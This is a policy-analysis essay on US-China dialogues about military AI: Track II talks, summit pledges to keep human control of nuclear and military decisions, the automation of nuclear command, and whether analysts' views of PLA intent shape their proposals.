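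Sun goes further than Kahl. He wants China, the United States and other powers to agree on which military uses of AI are off limits. He also suggests that they notify one another before deploying AI systems, report after operations and run crisis simulations together. Advance notice of deployments would reveal more than notice of exercises, because the US Navy would learn which systems the PLA considered ready for use and perhaps where it was sending them. A force trying to catch up would usually prefer to hide this. Sun's suggestion shows that some Chinese experts will consider openness, but not that the PLA will.

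Sun also addresses the systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces, which complicate Kahl's nuclear pledge. He thinks trying to separate these systems may be impractical or even harmful, and would rather improve each side's ability to judge during a crisis whether an alarming signal reflects a malfunction or an attack. By 2026 Sun had become more cautious about military talks in general. He wrote that the two governments should first build on principles they already shared rather than rush into substantive military dialogue, and that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic.

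The Americans and the Chinese in the collection differ most over trust. Kahl thinks limited measures could build a foundation for wider talks. Xiao argues that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable path, and Sun expects technical agreements to remain fragile without it. If Xiao and Sun are right, ranking accidents can start a conversation, but the two countries will still have to deal with their fears about each other's aims.

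### The 2026 paper on human control

In September 2026, about two weeks before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which came out of the dialogue. Sisson wrote the American view, and Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote the Chinese one.

According to AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should have authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure. This is weaker than Kahl's pledge because it would allow such an attack if a person ordered it. The PLA would find Sisson's rule easier to accept if it relied on cyberattacks to offset American strengths, but the rule would protect American networks less.

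The rule could also make an accident more dangerous. A Chinese program might exceed its instructions and enter an American nuclear network. If both governments had promised that only people would order these attacks, US officials might conclude that someone in Beijing had ordered this one.

Jiang proposed a military hotline that could help in that situation by letting one government tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. He worries that one country's defensive software could react to suspicious activity, the other country could mistake the reaction for an attack, and both could escalate before anyone understands what happened. But Carla Freeman, of Johns Hopkins University, points out that Chinese officials do not want to talk to Americans until their top leaders have decided how to respond, which can take days. A hotline for fast-moving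 incidents would work only if China's leaders let officers answer it without waiting for instructions.

Jiang also wants red lines to stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the phrase to justify different degrees of autonomy.

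The American glossary sets three conditions for such control: operators must make informed, conscious decisions, they must know enough to ensure that an attack is lawful, and the weapon's design, testing and training must let them control it effectively. An officer who approved 500 software-selected targets with one click would probably fail the first two conditions, although a government could truthfully say that a human had decided. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, calls for more research on real military systems to establish what the phrase means in practice.

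### Thailand and the draft code of conduct

The Americans and Chinese who met in Thailand in May 2024 were part of a separate dialogue. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined it around 2020. Its members were then drafting definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for the military use of autonomous weapons. The code was probably the draft that the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organization in Geneva, published in 2021. Shanahan recalls that the two sides were "talking past each other" until they wrote their definitions down.

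In one exercise, an imaginary country's weapon killed another country's pilot because its algorithm made a mistake. Participants realized that nobody would believe the death was an accident if relations were as tense as those between Washington and Beijing. A former senior US official called this "a big eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles.

The group therefore turned to standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents. Neither China nor the Pentagon would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the standards would address how each side could trust the other to find the cause of an accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. A military that had followed such standards for years would be more believable when it blamed a death on a malfunction. The American team hoped to finalize the standards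 in Thailand and planned to take up the use of AI in chemical and biological weapons next.

### The nuclear dialogue of 2004 to 2019

An older dialogue on nuclear weapons shows what such talks can achieve over many years. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) collects assessments by the dialogue's American and Chinese participants, who had met 22 times, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. A Pentagon agency had spent about $5 million on the talks. As US defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld had wanted the two militaries to "demystify" themselves to each other.

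These were Track 1.5 talks. The Beijing meetings grew from 29 people in 2004 to more than 80, including serving and retired PLA officers. Officers from China's nuclear missile force first attended in 2009 as observers and later gave presentations.

Chinese participants told the Americans that the PLA's official military dictionary defines parity as mutual vulnerability, which does not require equal numbers. An American who hears that the PLA wants parity may therefore misread its intent and expect China to build as many weapons as the United States, when a Chinese officer using the dictionary's definition may mean only that each country could do the other unacceptable harm.

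The two sides also disagreed about how confidence develops. The Americans thought practical cooperation among working-level officials would gradually improve political relations, while the Chinese thought leaders had to establish confidence first. The Chinese side cited exchanges between nuclear laboratories in the 1990s, which ended after a US congressional committee accused China of spying. Xiao's insistence on trust in the AI dialogue follows the same reasoning.

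The nuclear dialogue broke down as relations worsened. China postponed the 2018 Beijing meeting after Washington imposed sanctions on a PLA department, and some Chinese participants complained of harassment at American airports. The Pentagon agency ended its support in 2019. The talks were producing fewer new insights and drawing fewer senior Chinese officers, and Beijing still refused official nuclear talks. Washington had warned that it would not accept the unofficial talks as a permanent substitute for official ones. The Chinese participants thought this was a mistake because they considered the unofficial talks useful even if they never led to official ones.

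Looking back in 2020, members of both teams wanted more crisis simulations and joint studies. The Americans stressed that PLA officers, including some from the missile force, had to attend. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms-control official, suggested using unofficial talks to explore ideas that were not ready for diplomats and passing the results to official talks.

### Do the talks change minds or policy?

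Schneider said in 2025 that nobody in the Brookings-Tsinghua AI talks could speak directly for either military. The Tsinghua centre does have some military connections. In 2020 its academic committee included Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who had taken part in the nuclear dialogue. But even well-connected experts may have little influence. When the Obama administration proposed official talks on strategic stability, China's nuclear experts apparently all advised accepting, but the Party refused. Sun's red lines are therefore better evidence of what Chinese scholars will discuss than of what the PLA will accept.

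Talking to Chinese experts has sometimes changed American views of Chinese intent. According to Yao, the American nuclear experts stopped questioning the sincerity of China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. In other cases the talks made Americans more suspicious. By 2009 the participants had compiled a long list of mutual misperceptions, and the Americans concluded that China's leaders would rather criticize US policy than clear them up. When the Americans later warned that basing nuclear and conventional missiles together was dangerous, they heard that their concern had only confirmed China's decision to do so.

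What the Americans learned also became outdated. For years, Chinese participants had explained why their country needed only a small nuclear force. By 2020 that force was growing faster, and Roberts asked whether the old reasoning still guided it. An accurate account of PLA thinking on AI could become outdated even sooner.

There is less evidence that the AI dialogue changed anyone's mind. Meserole's memos changed what participants believed about how the other side understood AI failures, which is a separate matter from what they believed about its aims. After seven years of meetings, Edelman still described the two governments as not trusting each other.

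The best evidence that an unofficial proposal reached policy is the statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams had already agreed on that principle, and Kahl said they were proud that the leaders endorsed it. But in 2021 the NSCAI had recommended seeking the same commitment from China, and that principle already matched US policy. The dialogue may have shown American officials that Beijing would accept the idea, but no public record confirms this.

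A participant in the Thailand talks claimed that without Track II dialogues, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. Even if that is true, the unofficial talks did not prepare the two governments well for their official AI talks in May 2024, by which time the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the official talks "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

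The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles both Kahl's communication procedures and Jiang's hotline. Lonergan traces it to a proposal that US officials made to China's vice premier, He Lifeng, shortly before the summit. Those officials may have taken the idea from the dialogues or from Cold War hotlines. As of mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals. If the two governments adopted one of the more unusual ideas, such as Kahl's proposal that they promise not to fake each other's official messages, that would be stronger evidence that the dialogues had influenced them.

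## The summit pledges on human control, 2024 to 2026

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan quotes this from the White House summary, and Reuters reported at the time that the Chinese summary contained the same point. The two leaders did not define human control or provide for inspections.

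Americans who disagree about what the PLA wants, or about how likely Beijing is to keep its word, can all support this pledge because Chinese cheating would not put the United States at a disadvantage. If Beijing secretly let software launch its missiles, Washington could not make itself safer by doing the same, which would only add a second system that might fail. The NSCAI could recommend the pledge in 2021 for the same reason.

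This reasoning is weaker for a country that fears a disarming first strike. If an attack might kill its leaders or cut them off from their missiles, the threat of automatic retaliation could help to deter it. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea, so it has little need for such a threat. China has a smaller force and worries more about losing it, so Chinese leaders may have thought they would give up more by making the pledge.

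### Why Beijing waited until 2024

The United States, Britain and France had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Outsiders can only infer why Beijing did not do so then. China has long wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and a promise of human control could look like a lesser substitute offered by Washington. Talks on human control would also raise questions about Chinese command arrangements, which the PLA keeps secret. In July 2024 Beijing suspended arms-control talks with Washington over US arms sales to Taiwan.

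The pledge may also have threatened a military option. The Pentagon has reported that the PLA is working towards launching its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. Automation would be useful to a commander with only minutes to respond.

Still, Xi gave up little by agreeing, since an automatic launch system would have taken the most important military decision away from him. Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the regime and the Party as well as to international security, and a machine that could start a nuclear war without the Party's approval would pose both risks. In return, Xi got an American promise that covered a much larger arsenal, and some credit as a responsible nuclear power. Biden had only two months left in office, so he could not press for much more.

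### The "Super Intelligence" dialogue

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit on 14 and 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese spokesman announced that they had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* reports that he was confirming earlier remarks by Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary.

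Bessent's role reflects a change in who runs the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier official talks. An analysis from Fudan University cites reports that the trade negotiators are now the main coordinators on AI matters. It describes the trade teams' frequent meetings and fairly stable channel as an advantage, but predicts that they will concentrate on export controls and the governance of AI models. Neither team represents its country's armed forces.

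Beijing seemed to value the dialogue partly for its effect on the wider relationship. In June the People's Daily called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators also presented the planned talks as a sign of Chinese strength, claiming that Washington had asked for them because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Such meetings benefit a government that wants the world to treat it as an equal AI power, even if they produce no limits.

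China and the United States discussed AI in September as part of their economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, since Trump dislikes the term "AI" and has replaced it.

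The Chinese text appeared the next day. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. But the Chinese version, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets beside the American one, still uses "AI". It also puts the next exchange "in November 2026", where the American text has "by November 2026". These differences are minor, but they are a reason to check American officials' accounts of what Beijing has agreed to against the text Beijing publishes.

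Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Lonergan describes the original American proposal as a way to give notice of AI-related national security incidents. The two governments' published sentences do not mention national security, so they could cover either a runaway military drone or a commercial model that shuts down a bank.

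### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him as saying they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

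These promises differ a good deal in scope. Taken literally, "any military decisions" includes choosing a fuel truck's route and firing a ship's automatic gun at an incoming missile. The rule about "major military actions" would let software do both. It would probably forbid a program from starting an attack on another country's satellites, though Bessent did not say what counts as major.

The two promises also differ in what the human must do. A person can be "involved" by switching a weapon on in the morning or by approving each shot. Later in the interview Bessent offered a third version, that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". This wording would allow an officer to send 200 drones towards a port and let them choose their own targets.

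The promise about major actions fits American policy better than a promise of human involvement in every military decision. Pentagon rules allow weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. American diplomats in Geneva were resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons that same week. If Trump had made the broader promise in Shenzhen, he would have accepted more than his diplomats were refusing.

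Beijing's account of the meeting confirms neither promise. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The report does not mention military decisions or state that Trump agreed with him. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes contrasting positions, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

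| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same point |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Bessent spoke of an AI dialogue | Confirmed publicly within days |
| Washington, September 2026 | SI dialogue, next exchange "by November 2026"; channel for "SI incidents" | AI dialogue, next exchange "in November 2026"; channel for "AI incidents"; "AI must be kept under human control" |
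| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in "any military decisions"; no autonomy for "major military actions" | AI "always remains under human control" |

A sentence from Bessent, a treasury secretary, on television is weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment than the matching summaries of 2024. Xinhua's omission does not prove him wrong, because Chinese summaries of summits leave things out and Beijing may have endorsed the idea elsewhere. The presidents of China, Russia and the United States also met in Shenzhen, and a reporter at the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026* described their joint declaration as covering a wide range of issues.

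It is also uncertain whether the dialogue met on time. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) referred to a "new Shenzhen dialogue", so the two governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the promised exchange. No separate session seems to have been announced by the end of November.

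In late November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a common text.

### How each reading interprets the pledges

Analysts who think the PLA seeks dominance can dismiss the pledges, like an agreement to set up a hotline, as almost worthless evidence of intent. Xi promised to keep a power he did not want to give up, and nobody can check whether he has kept it. After the May summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) judged that strategic competition was unchanged and that future engagement would include testing commitments. These analysts can still recommend keeping the nuclear pledge because Washington gives up nothing by doing so. They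 would object only if Washington offered something in return, such as advanced chips.

On the parity reading, the pledges show that both governments fear the same accident. Lonergan thinks the two governments share concerns about AI's role in nuclear decisions, and Xi called for human control at both the September and November meetings. But in Chinese politics "human control" may also mean the Party's control over chatbots and the companies that make them. Xi's words show that he worries about AI escaping control, but they are weaker evidence that the PLA worries about escalation with the United States.

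An analyst who holds the offset reading would focus on what the pledges leave out. The 2024 statement does not stop the PLA from using AI to jam satellites, find submarines or deceive American software. Even the ban on autonomy for major actions would barely constrain an offset strategy, because a Chinese general could order the opening attack on American networks and let software carry it out. Such an analyst would accept the pledge but would not treat it as a substitute for limits on those applications.

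The three groups no longer agree if the promise really covers any military decision. If an American operator needed five seconds to approve each of 200 targets, approving the whole attack would take almost 17 minutes, while a Chinese force that had broken the rule could attack at once. The United States would then be at a disadvantage if it alone kept the promise, and its advisers would again need to estimate how likely China was to comply.

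The order of events also makes more sense if the nuclear pledge requires no trust. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that red lines should come only after confidence-building has restored some trust. But Biden and Xi agreed on a red line almost two years before Washington and Beijing announced an incident channel. They could do so because each expected to obey the rule anyway. Agreeing on a red line first would probably fail for a rule that either side wanted to break.

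### What human control of nuclear use requires

Perry World House notes that public debate usually starts with an algorithm that decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. Governments have found that scenario fairly easy to disavow, but Perry World House says they have not formally renounced such systems. AI could also affect a nuclear decision less obviously, because the leader making it depends on many other people and machines.

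The nuclear command system (NC3) works in roughly six steps. The 2024 statement clearly covers only one of them:

| Step | What AI might do | Part of "the decision"? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect a possible launch | Separate missiles from space rockets and false signals | No |
| Officers assess the threat | Combine reports into an estimate that an attack is under way | Probably not |
| Advisers present options | Rank targets and predict the enemy's reply | Unclear |
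| The leader decides | Choose whether to launch | Yes |
| Officers send the order | Route it around damaged links | Only if software could create or alter an order |
| Crews carry it out | Plan flight paths or assign new targets | Unclear |

The United States had already set itself a wider rule in its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, which committed it to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning and advice, and "executing" covers the order and the launch. If Beijing adopted the same wording, the joint pledge would extend to the steps where militaries are most likely to introduce AI.

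A person in the loop does not help much if he cannot judge the software's output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning program detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in a million, then after an alarm the chance that an attack is under way is still only about 1%. In a severe crisis, when the chance of an attack that night might be one in 100, the same alarm would raise it to about 99%.

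But a crisis may also make the software less reliable, because jamming and unusual exercises produce signals it has never processed. If the false-alarm rate rose to one in 100, the probability of a real attack would fall to 50%. The screen might look the same in both cases. A leader therefore has to know how often the program is wrong in conditions like the present, and its designers may not know.

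Human control requires more than a final approval. Officers need evidence from a source that does not rely on the same software, such as a radar that can check a satellite's report. They also need training in when to disbelieve the program, and permission to wait without being punished. The PLA may find it hard to give that permission because its leaders distrust their officers' judgment. Software could also reduce a staff's debate to a single recommended option, leaving the leader formally free to refuse it but with no time to consider alternatives.

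It is also unclear whether a leader can decide in advance. The Soviet Union built the Perimeter system to help it retaliate if an attack killed its leaders. A leader who switched on a fully automatic version could claim that a human had made the decision, perhaps days before any attack. To rule this out, Washington and Beijing would need to say that a person must authorize each use after learning what has happened. Beijing might resist such a rule if it doubts its leaders would survive a first strike.

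### What the two sides could show each other

The secrecy that rules out inspections of other military AI applies even more strongly to NC3. The two governments could still exchange lists of the steps they forbid AI to perform and the principles behind them. For example, both might declare that a warning from software alone may never lead to a launch order. Their officers could then work through an invented false alarm together on a simulated command system that belongs to neither country. An American could ask when a Chinese officer would be allowed to doubt the computer. The answers might be rehearsed, but vague or contradictory ones would at least show that the officers had not worked out what the pledge required.

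Perry World House gives two reasons why such an agreement could be easier than it looks. First, militaries absorb new technology slowly, so the capabilities it covered would keep changing for years rather than months. Second, much AI comes from private companies, so the standards for testing it are already partly public, and negotiators could refer to them without exposing classified programmes. The second reason applies better to general-purpose models than to warning systems, whose error rates depend on secret data about an enemy's missiles.

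Such exchanges would need people who know how nuclear forces operate. The current channel is between a treasury secretary and a vice premier who handle tariffs and chip exports, and neither can say how much missile officers in his own country rely on computer warnings.

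## Whether proposals really follow from readings of intent

An analyst's reading of the PLA's intent need not dictate what he proposes. If it did, the dominance reading would lead to export controls and stronger forces, the parity reading to talks, and the offset reading to limits on jamming or submarine tracking. Many published proposals do not fit this pattern. Five American ones fit it especially poorly, because each examines the PLA's plans for AI and then recommends a mix of measures that the pattern would assign to different readings. These five are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often a reading does dictate a proposal.

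### Five mixed packages

Ryan Fedasiuk's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), written for CSET, offers evidence mainly for the parity reading. The Chinese officers, engineers and academics whose articles he read feared that American AI would overwhelm China's air defences and leave it less time to respond to an attack. They also tended to overestimate US capabilities, a tendency Fedasiuk compared to the Cold War fear of a "missile gap".

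Some of his advice follows from this. He wanted US military leaders to think hard before building certain systems, such as one that tracks China's mobile missile launchers autonomously. He also favoured confidence-building measures and "assertive negotiations", including talks on banning certain autonomous weapons, which he would have kept separate from efforts to limit China's nuclear arsenal. But his first recommendation was to restrict the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips. That is hard to reconcile with the rest, because the Chinese experts often cited their lag behind the United States as a reason to invest more in military AI, and a policy that preserved the lag would leave that reason in place.

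Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, found signs of all three aims. The PLA worried about falling behind and concentrated on "asymmetric approaches" to the US military, and Xi had instructed it to surpass those ahead of it. She had little faith in Beijing's promises. In her view, China practised "legal warfare", using international law to constrain its adversaries while evading the constraints itself.

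Despite her scepticism, Kania recommended talks at every level, from unofficial experts to serving officers, with safety and testing among the subjects. She named semiconductors as a critical Chinese weakness but did not recommend withholding them. The export controls she did recommend were meant to keep autonomous weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. As someone worried about a spiral would, she also advised the Pentagon to be careful about how it announced new programmes, since publicity for the Third Offset Strategy may have made the PLA redouble its efforts.

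Stokes and Alexander Sullivan put more weight on Chinese ambition. In CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023), they wrote that the PLA wants AI to give it an edge over the United States. They sorted the possible responses into three groups:

- limiting China's military AI while improving America's
- managing military AI responsibly at home, whatever China does
- diplomacy with China and other countries

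One set of nine recommendations included all three kinds of proposal. Two were to constrain China and build up US forces, and three concerned diplomacy with Beijing through confidence-building measures, general crisis channels, and the inclusion of military AI in nuclear talks. Rules for US forces, such as requiring commanders to test a weapon before using it, fit none of the readings of Chinese intent because they don't depend on trusting or fearing China.

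RAND's Wang and colleagues say the PLA hopes to match or exceed US forces by mid-century, but they do not call for denial in their conclusions. They suggest watching PLA exercises, purchases from outside companies and postings of PLA personnel to civilian AI projects. They also suggest using back channels to discuss dangers that PLA authors rarely mention, including escalation, political instability and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The back-channel proposal is based on what the PLA may have overlooked rather than on what it wants. The talks would work less well if PLA authors avoid these subjects because they are secret, since the Chinese participants could then say little about them.

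The hardest case for the claim that proposals follow from readings of intent comes from CSET. Probasco and colleagues saw the PLA emphasizing ways to counter American strengths at sea and in space, as the offset reading predicts. A limit on attacking satellites or tracking submarines would match that reading, but they advised Washington to keep its lead in both areas, invest in hiding from Chinese sensors and deceiving them, and not relax chip controls. They wanted to talk with Beijing about decision-support software instead, because commanders who relied on it too much might misjudge a crisis. They thought such talks could lead to norms and minimum technical standards, but probably not to a binding agreement.

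| Proposal | Reading of intent | Measures of denial | Measures of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk, CSET (2020) | Mostly parity | Restrict PLA access to chips, data and skilled people | Confidence-building; talks on banning some AI weapons |
| Kania (2020) | All three | None against China | Talks on safety and testing; contacts between the militaries |
| Stokes and Sullivan, CNAS (2023) | Mostly dominance | Constrain China's military AI, but narrowly | Confidence-building; crisis channels; AI in nuclear diplomacy |
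| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Parity or dominance | None in the conclusions | Back channels on dangers missing from PLA writing |
| Probasco and colleagues (2026) | Mostly offset | Keep chip controls; evade and deceive Chinese sensors | Non-binding talks on decision-support software |

All five packages include some form of talks with China, whatever their reading of PLA intent. Only three include denial, and they are not the three one would expect from those readings. Fedasiuk wanted to restrict chips even though the Chinese authors he studied sounded afraid, while Kania, writing in the same year about a PLA under orders to surpass its rivals, did not. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to rule out a strict rule that seeing a PLA bent on dominance leads to proposals for denial and seeing one that wants parity leads to proposals for talks.

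### The same authors over time

Comparing an author's earlier and later work controls for some of the differences between people. Bresnick is a useful case because in 2024 he stressed the obstacles to Chinese military AI, and in 2026 he stressed its progress.

The conclusion of Bresnick's *Roadblocks* report recommended only that the United States and China discuss limits on AI in nuclear command, standards for testing military AI, and confidence-building measures. He doubted that military talks could produce binding agreements "in the current climate", but hoped they might forestall an arms race. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, published the same year, he called the technology a pressing concern for US security but wanted Americans to "right-size the threat" by studying the PLA's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

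By March 2026 the emphasis had changed. *China's AI Arsenal*, by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, described a PLA that was experimenting quickly and widely, and most of its advice was about helping the Pentagon buy, test and adopt AI faster. It still called diplomatic exchanges and Track II talks "crucial" for shaping norms, but only in one sentence of a long article. The following month Bresnick and McFaul argued for limiting China's access to American computing power. Support for dialogue had lasted, but the proposals now included much more competition and denial.

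A new view of Chinese intent does not explain this well. According to a CSET notice of his December 2024 article, *The Obstacles to China's AI Power*, China considers military AI essential "to rival or surpass" the US military. In 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that China wanted an advantage over the United States, which is much the same ambition. His account of the PLA's progress had changed more. He also had co-authors in 2026 and was studying what the PLA tried to buy rather than what Chinese scholars wrote, and Washington had begun to relax the chip controls.

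Stokes's position shifted less consistently. His February 2024 testimony repeated almost word for word the first two recommendations of the 2023 CNAS report, which were to constrain China's military AI and to keep US forces on the cutting edge. But he reduced the three recommendations on diplomacy with Beijing to one, and warned Congress's advisers to keep their expectations modest. Two years later, he and Remler devoted an article to urging Trump to talk to Xi.

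This is more simply explained by his writing for different readers than by his losing interest in dialogue and then coming to support it. The 2024 hearing was about competition with China, and a witness at such a hearing has to cover the whole of US policy. An opinion article before a summit usually argues for one thing the president could do there. His emphasis changed more than his ideas, since the 2024 testimony already listed human control of nuclear weapons as an early topic for talks.

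Stokes and Remler (2026) also defended talks on grounds that require no confidence in Beijing. They wrote that successful talks would lower the risk of a superpower conflict, and that if China walked out or used them for show, Washington would look responsible and Beijing "recalcitrant". This argument puts the threshold in the model of restraint at zero, unless Beijing can use the talks to delay American measures, as some hawks fear.

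Remler's next publication makes the link between reading and proposal look even weaker. A month after he called for talks, *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) traced the main dangers of Chinese AI to the nature of the Communist Party. It described the Party's core interests as nonnegotiable and unlimited in scope, about as dark a view of Chinese aims as any in this debate. None of its six recommendations involved talking to Beijing. The Commerce Department would publish a security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release and report twice a year on China's AI industry. The Energy Department would test the models in a classified programme, and the State Department would meet a core group of allies every month. The other two covered cybersecurity warnings and testing by cloud companies.

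Remler may not have changed his mind about talks, since *Red Lines* is mostly about commercial models and his article with Stokes was about military AI. But a reader would take him for a supporter of denial after reading only *Red Lines*, and of engagement after reading only the article. The same could be true of Fedasiuk, Kania or anyone else judged by a single publication.

Kania's advice was more consistent. According to a summary by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, she had already recommended in her 2017 CNAS report that the United States build on its advantage in skilled people and reduce the risks that military AI posed to strategic stability. Three years later, she still recommended both investing in US forces and taking measures to prevent accidents and escalation.

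### What else could explain the proposals

The perceived gap between the two militaries is the most obvious alternative to intent as an explanation for the proposals. Fedasiuk believed the United States was ahead, so he advised it to preserve its advantages without rushing into unproven weapons. The 2026 CSET paper predicted that the PLA would keep the gap narrow, so it called for faster American procurement. The gap is also consistent with the change in Bresnick's work. But it does not explain the support for talks, which Fedasiuk recommended when he thought the United States was comfortably ahead and the CSET paper recommended with China close behind.

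Remler objects to basing policy on the gap between American and Chinese AI at all. He argues that rankings make Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese system that could conduct a cyber campaign by itself would endanger the United States even if an American system were better.

An institution's mission can influence what its researchers propose. The CNAS programme that employs Remler says it aims to secure "America's edge" in new technologies while managing their risks, which is close to a mixed package. RAND's paper came from a centre that studies artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. Michael Chase and William Marcellino, two of the paper's four authors, had already written about the "hard national security problems" such AI would create, and the paper cites their work when it lists the dangers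 that PLA authors neglect. The centre's interests may therefore explain the paper's proposed agenda better than the PLA's aims do.

But an institution's mission cannot explain why two CNAS publications differed so much within a month, and CNAS says it takes no institutional positions. Funding does not explain the difference between proposals either. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported *Red Lines* and also helped fund the RAND paper that suggests back channels with China.

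The administration in office affects what analysts think is worth recommending. In 2024 Stokes called the existing chip controls "smart" and asked only that officials keep them up to date. By February 2026 the CSET authors had to argue against relaxing them, because the Trump administration had just begun to consider sales of the H200. Both wanted to keep advanced chips from the PLA, but US policy had changed. The administration doesn't explain every difference, though, since Fedasiuk and Kania disagreed about chips while writing under the same president.

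Summits have a similar effect on proposals for talks. Singer (2026), a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, published his case for dialogue in the week of the Beijing summit. Stokes and Remler had published theirs shortly before it. Singer thought 2026 was a much better time for talks than 2024. American models had recently found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and he expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. A criminal could misuse a model built in either country, so this argument would hold whatever the PLA intended.

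None of the five packages recommends a broad cap on military AI, perhaps because limits on software are hard to verify, but the authors mostly give political reasons. Bresnick blamed the climate between the two countries, and Kania thought the major militaries would refuse any serious constraint because they wanted the advantages AI might bring.

Fear of accidents best explains why every set of proposals includes talks. Kania worried that the PLA, which has no recent experience of war, might expect too much of new weapons or make mistakes with them. An inexperienced military could make these errors whether its aims were defensive or aggressive. CSET researchers noticed that the PLA wanted software to interpret world events from news and other public data. If Chinese leaders came to rely on it, they might misread an American signal, and Washington would have to find new ways to show restraint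 or resolve.

In their Brookings article of July 2026, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander proposed a dialogue on such shared dangers. The two governments would exchange technical practices on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable AI, without negotiating an arms-control deal. The dialogue would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. An American who wanted to deny China chips could therefore support it without giving anything up. Beijing might find it less attractive for the same reason, since access to chips is one of the topics it most wants to discuss.

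Analysts who fear accidents still have to judge whether the PLA would answer a call in a crisis. But even someone who believes the PLA only wants parity can doubt that it would answer.

### What the reading does predict

How an author reads Chinese intent does not predict whether their proposals include talks, and it poorly predicts whether they include denial. It may better predict how much attention each receives. Bresnick devoted his whole conclusion to dialogue after reading anxious Chinese scholars, but only one sentence to it after studying an ambitious procurement programme. However, his view of Chinese progress also predicts this change. The order of recommendations is weaker evidence, because Fedasiuk put denial first despite finding much Chinese fear, and authors may list measures by custom or convenience.

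An author's reading of PLA intent more clearly influences which technologies the author singles out. Fedasiuk questioned a system for tracking missile launchers because Chinese experts feared losing the ability to retaliate. Probasco and colleagues concentrated on satellites and submarines because they thought the PLA wanted to counter American strengths there. But neither reading determined the policy response. Someone who shared Fedasiuk's view of Chinese fears could still want the tracking system for use in a war, and someone who agreed with Probasco and colleagues about the PLA's aims could propose a treaty to protect satellites.

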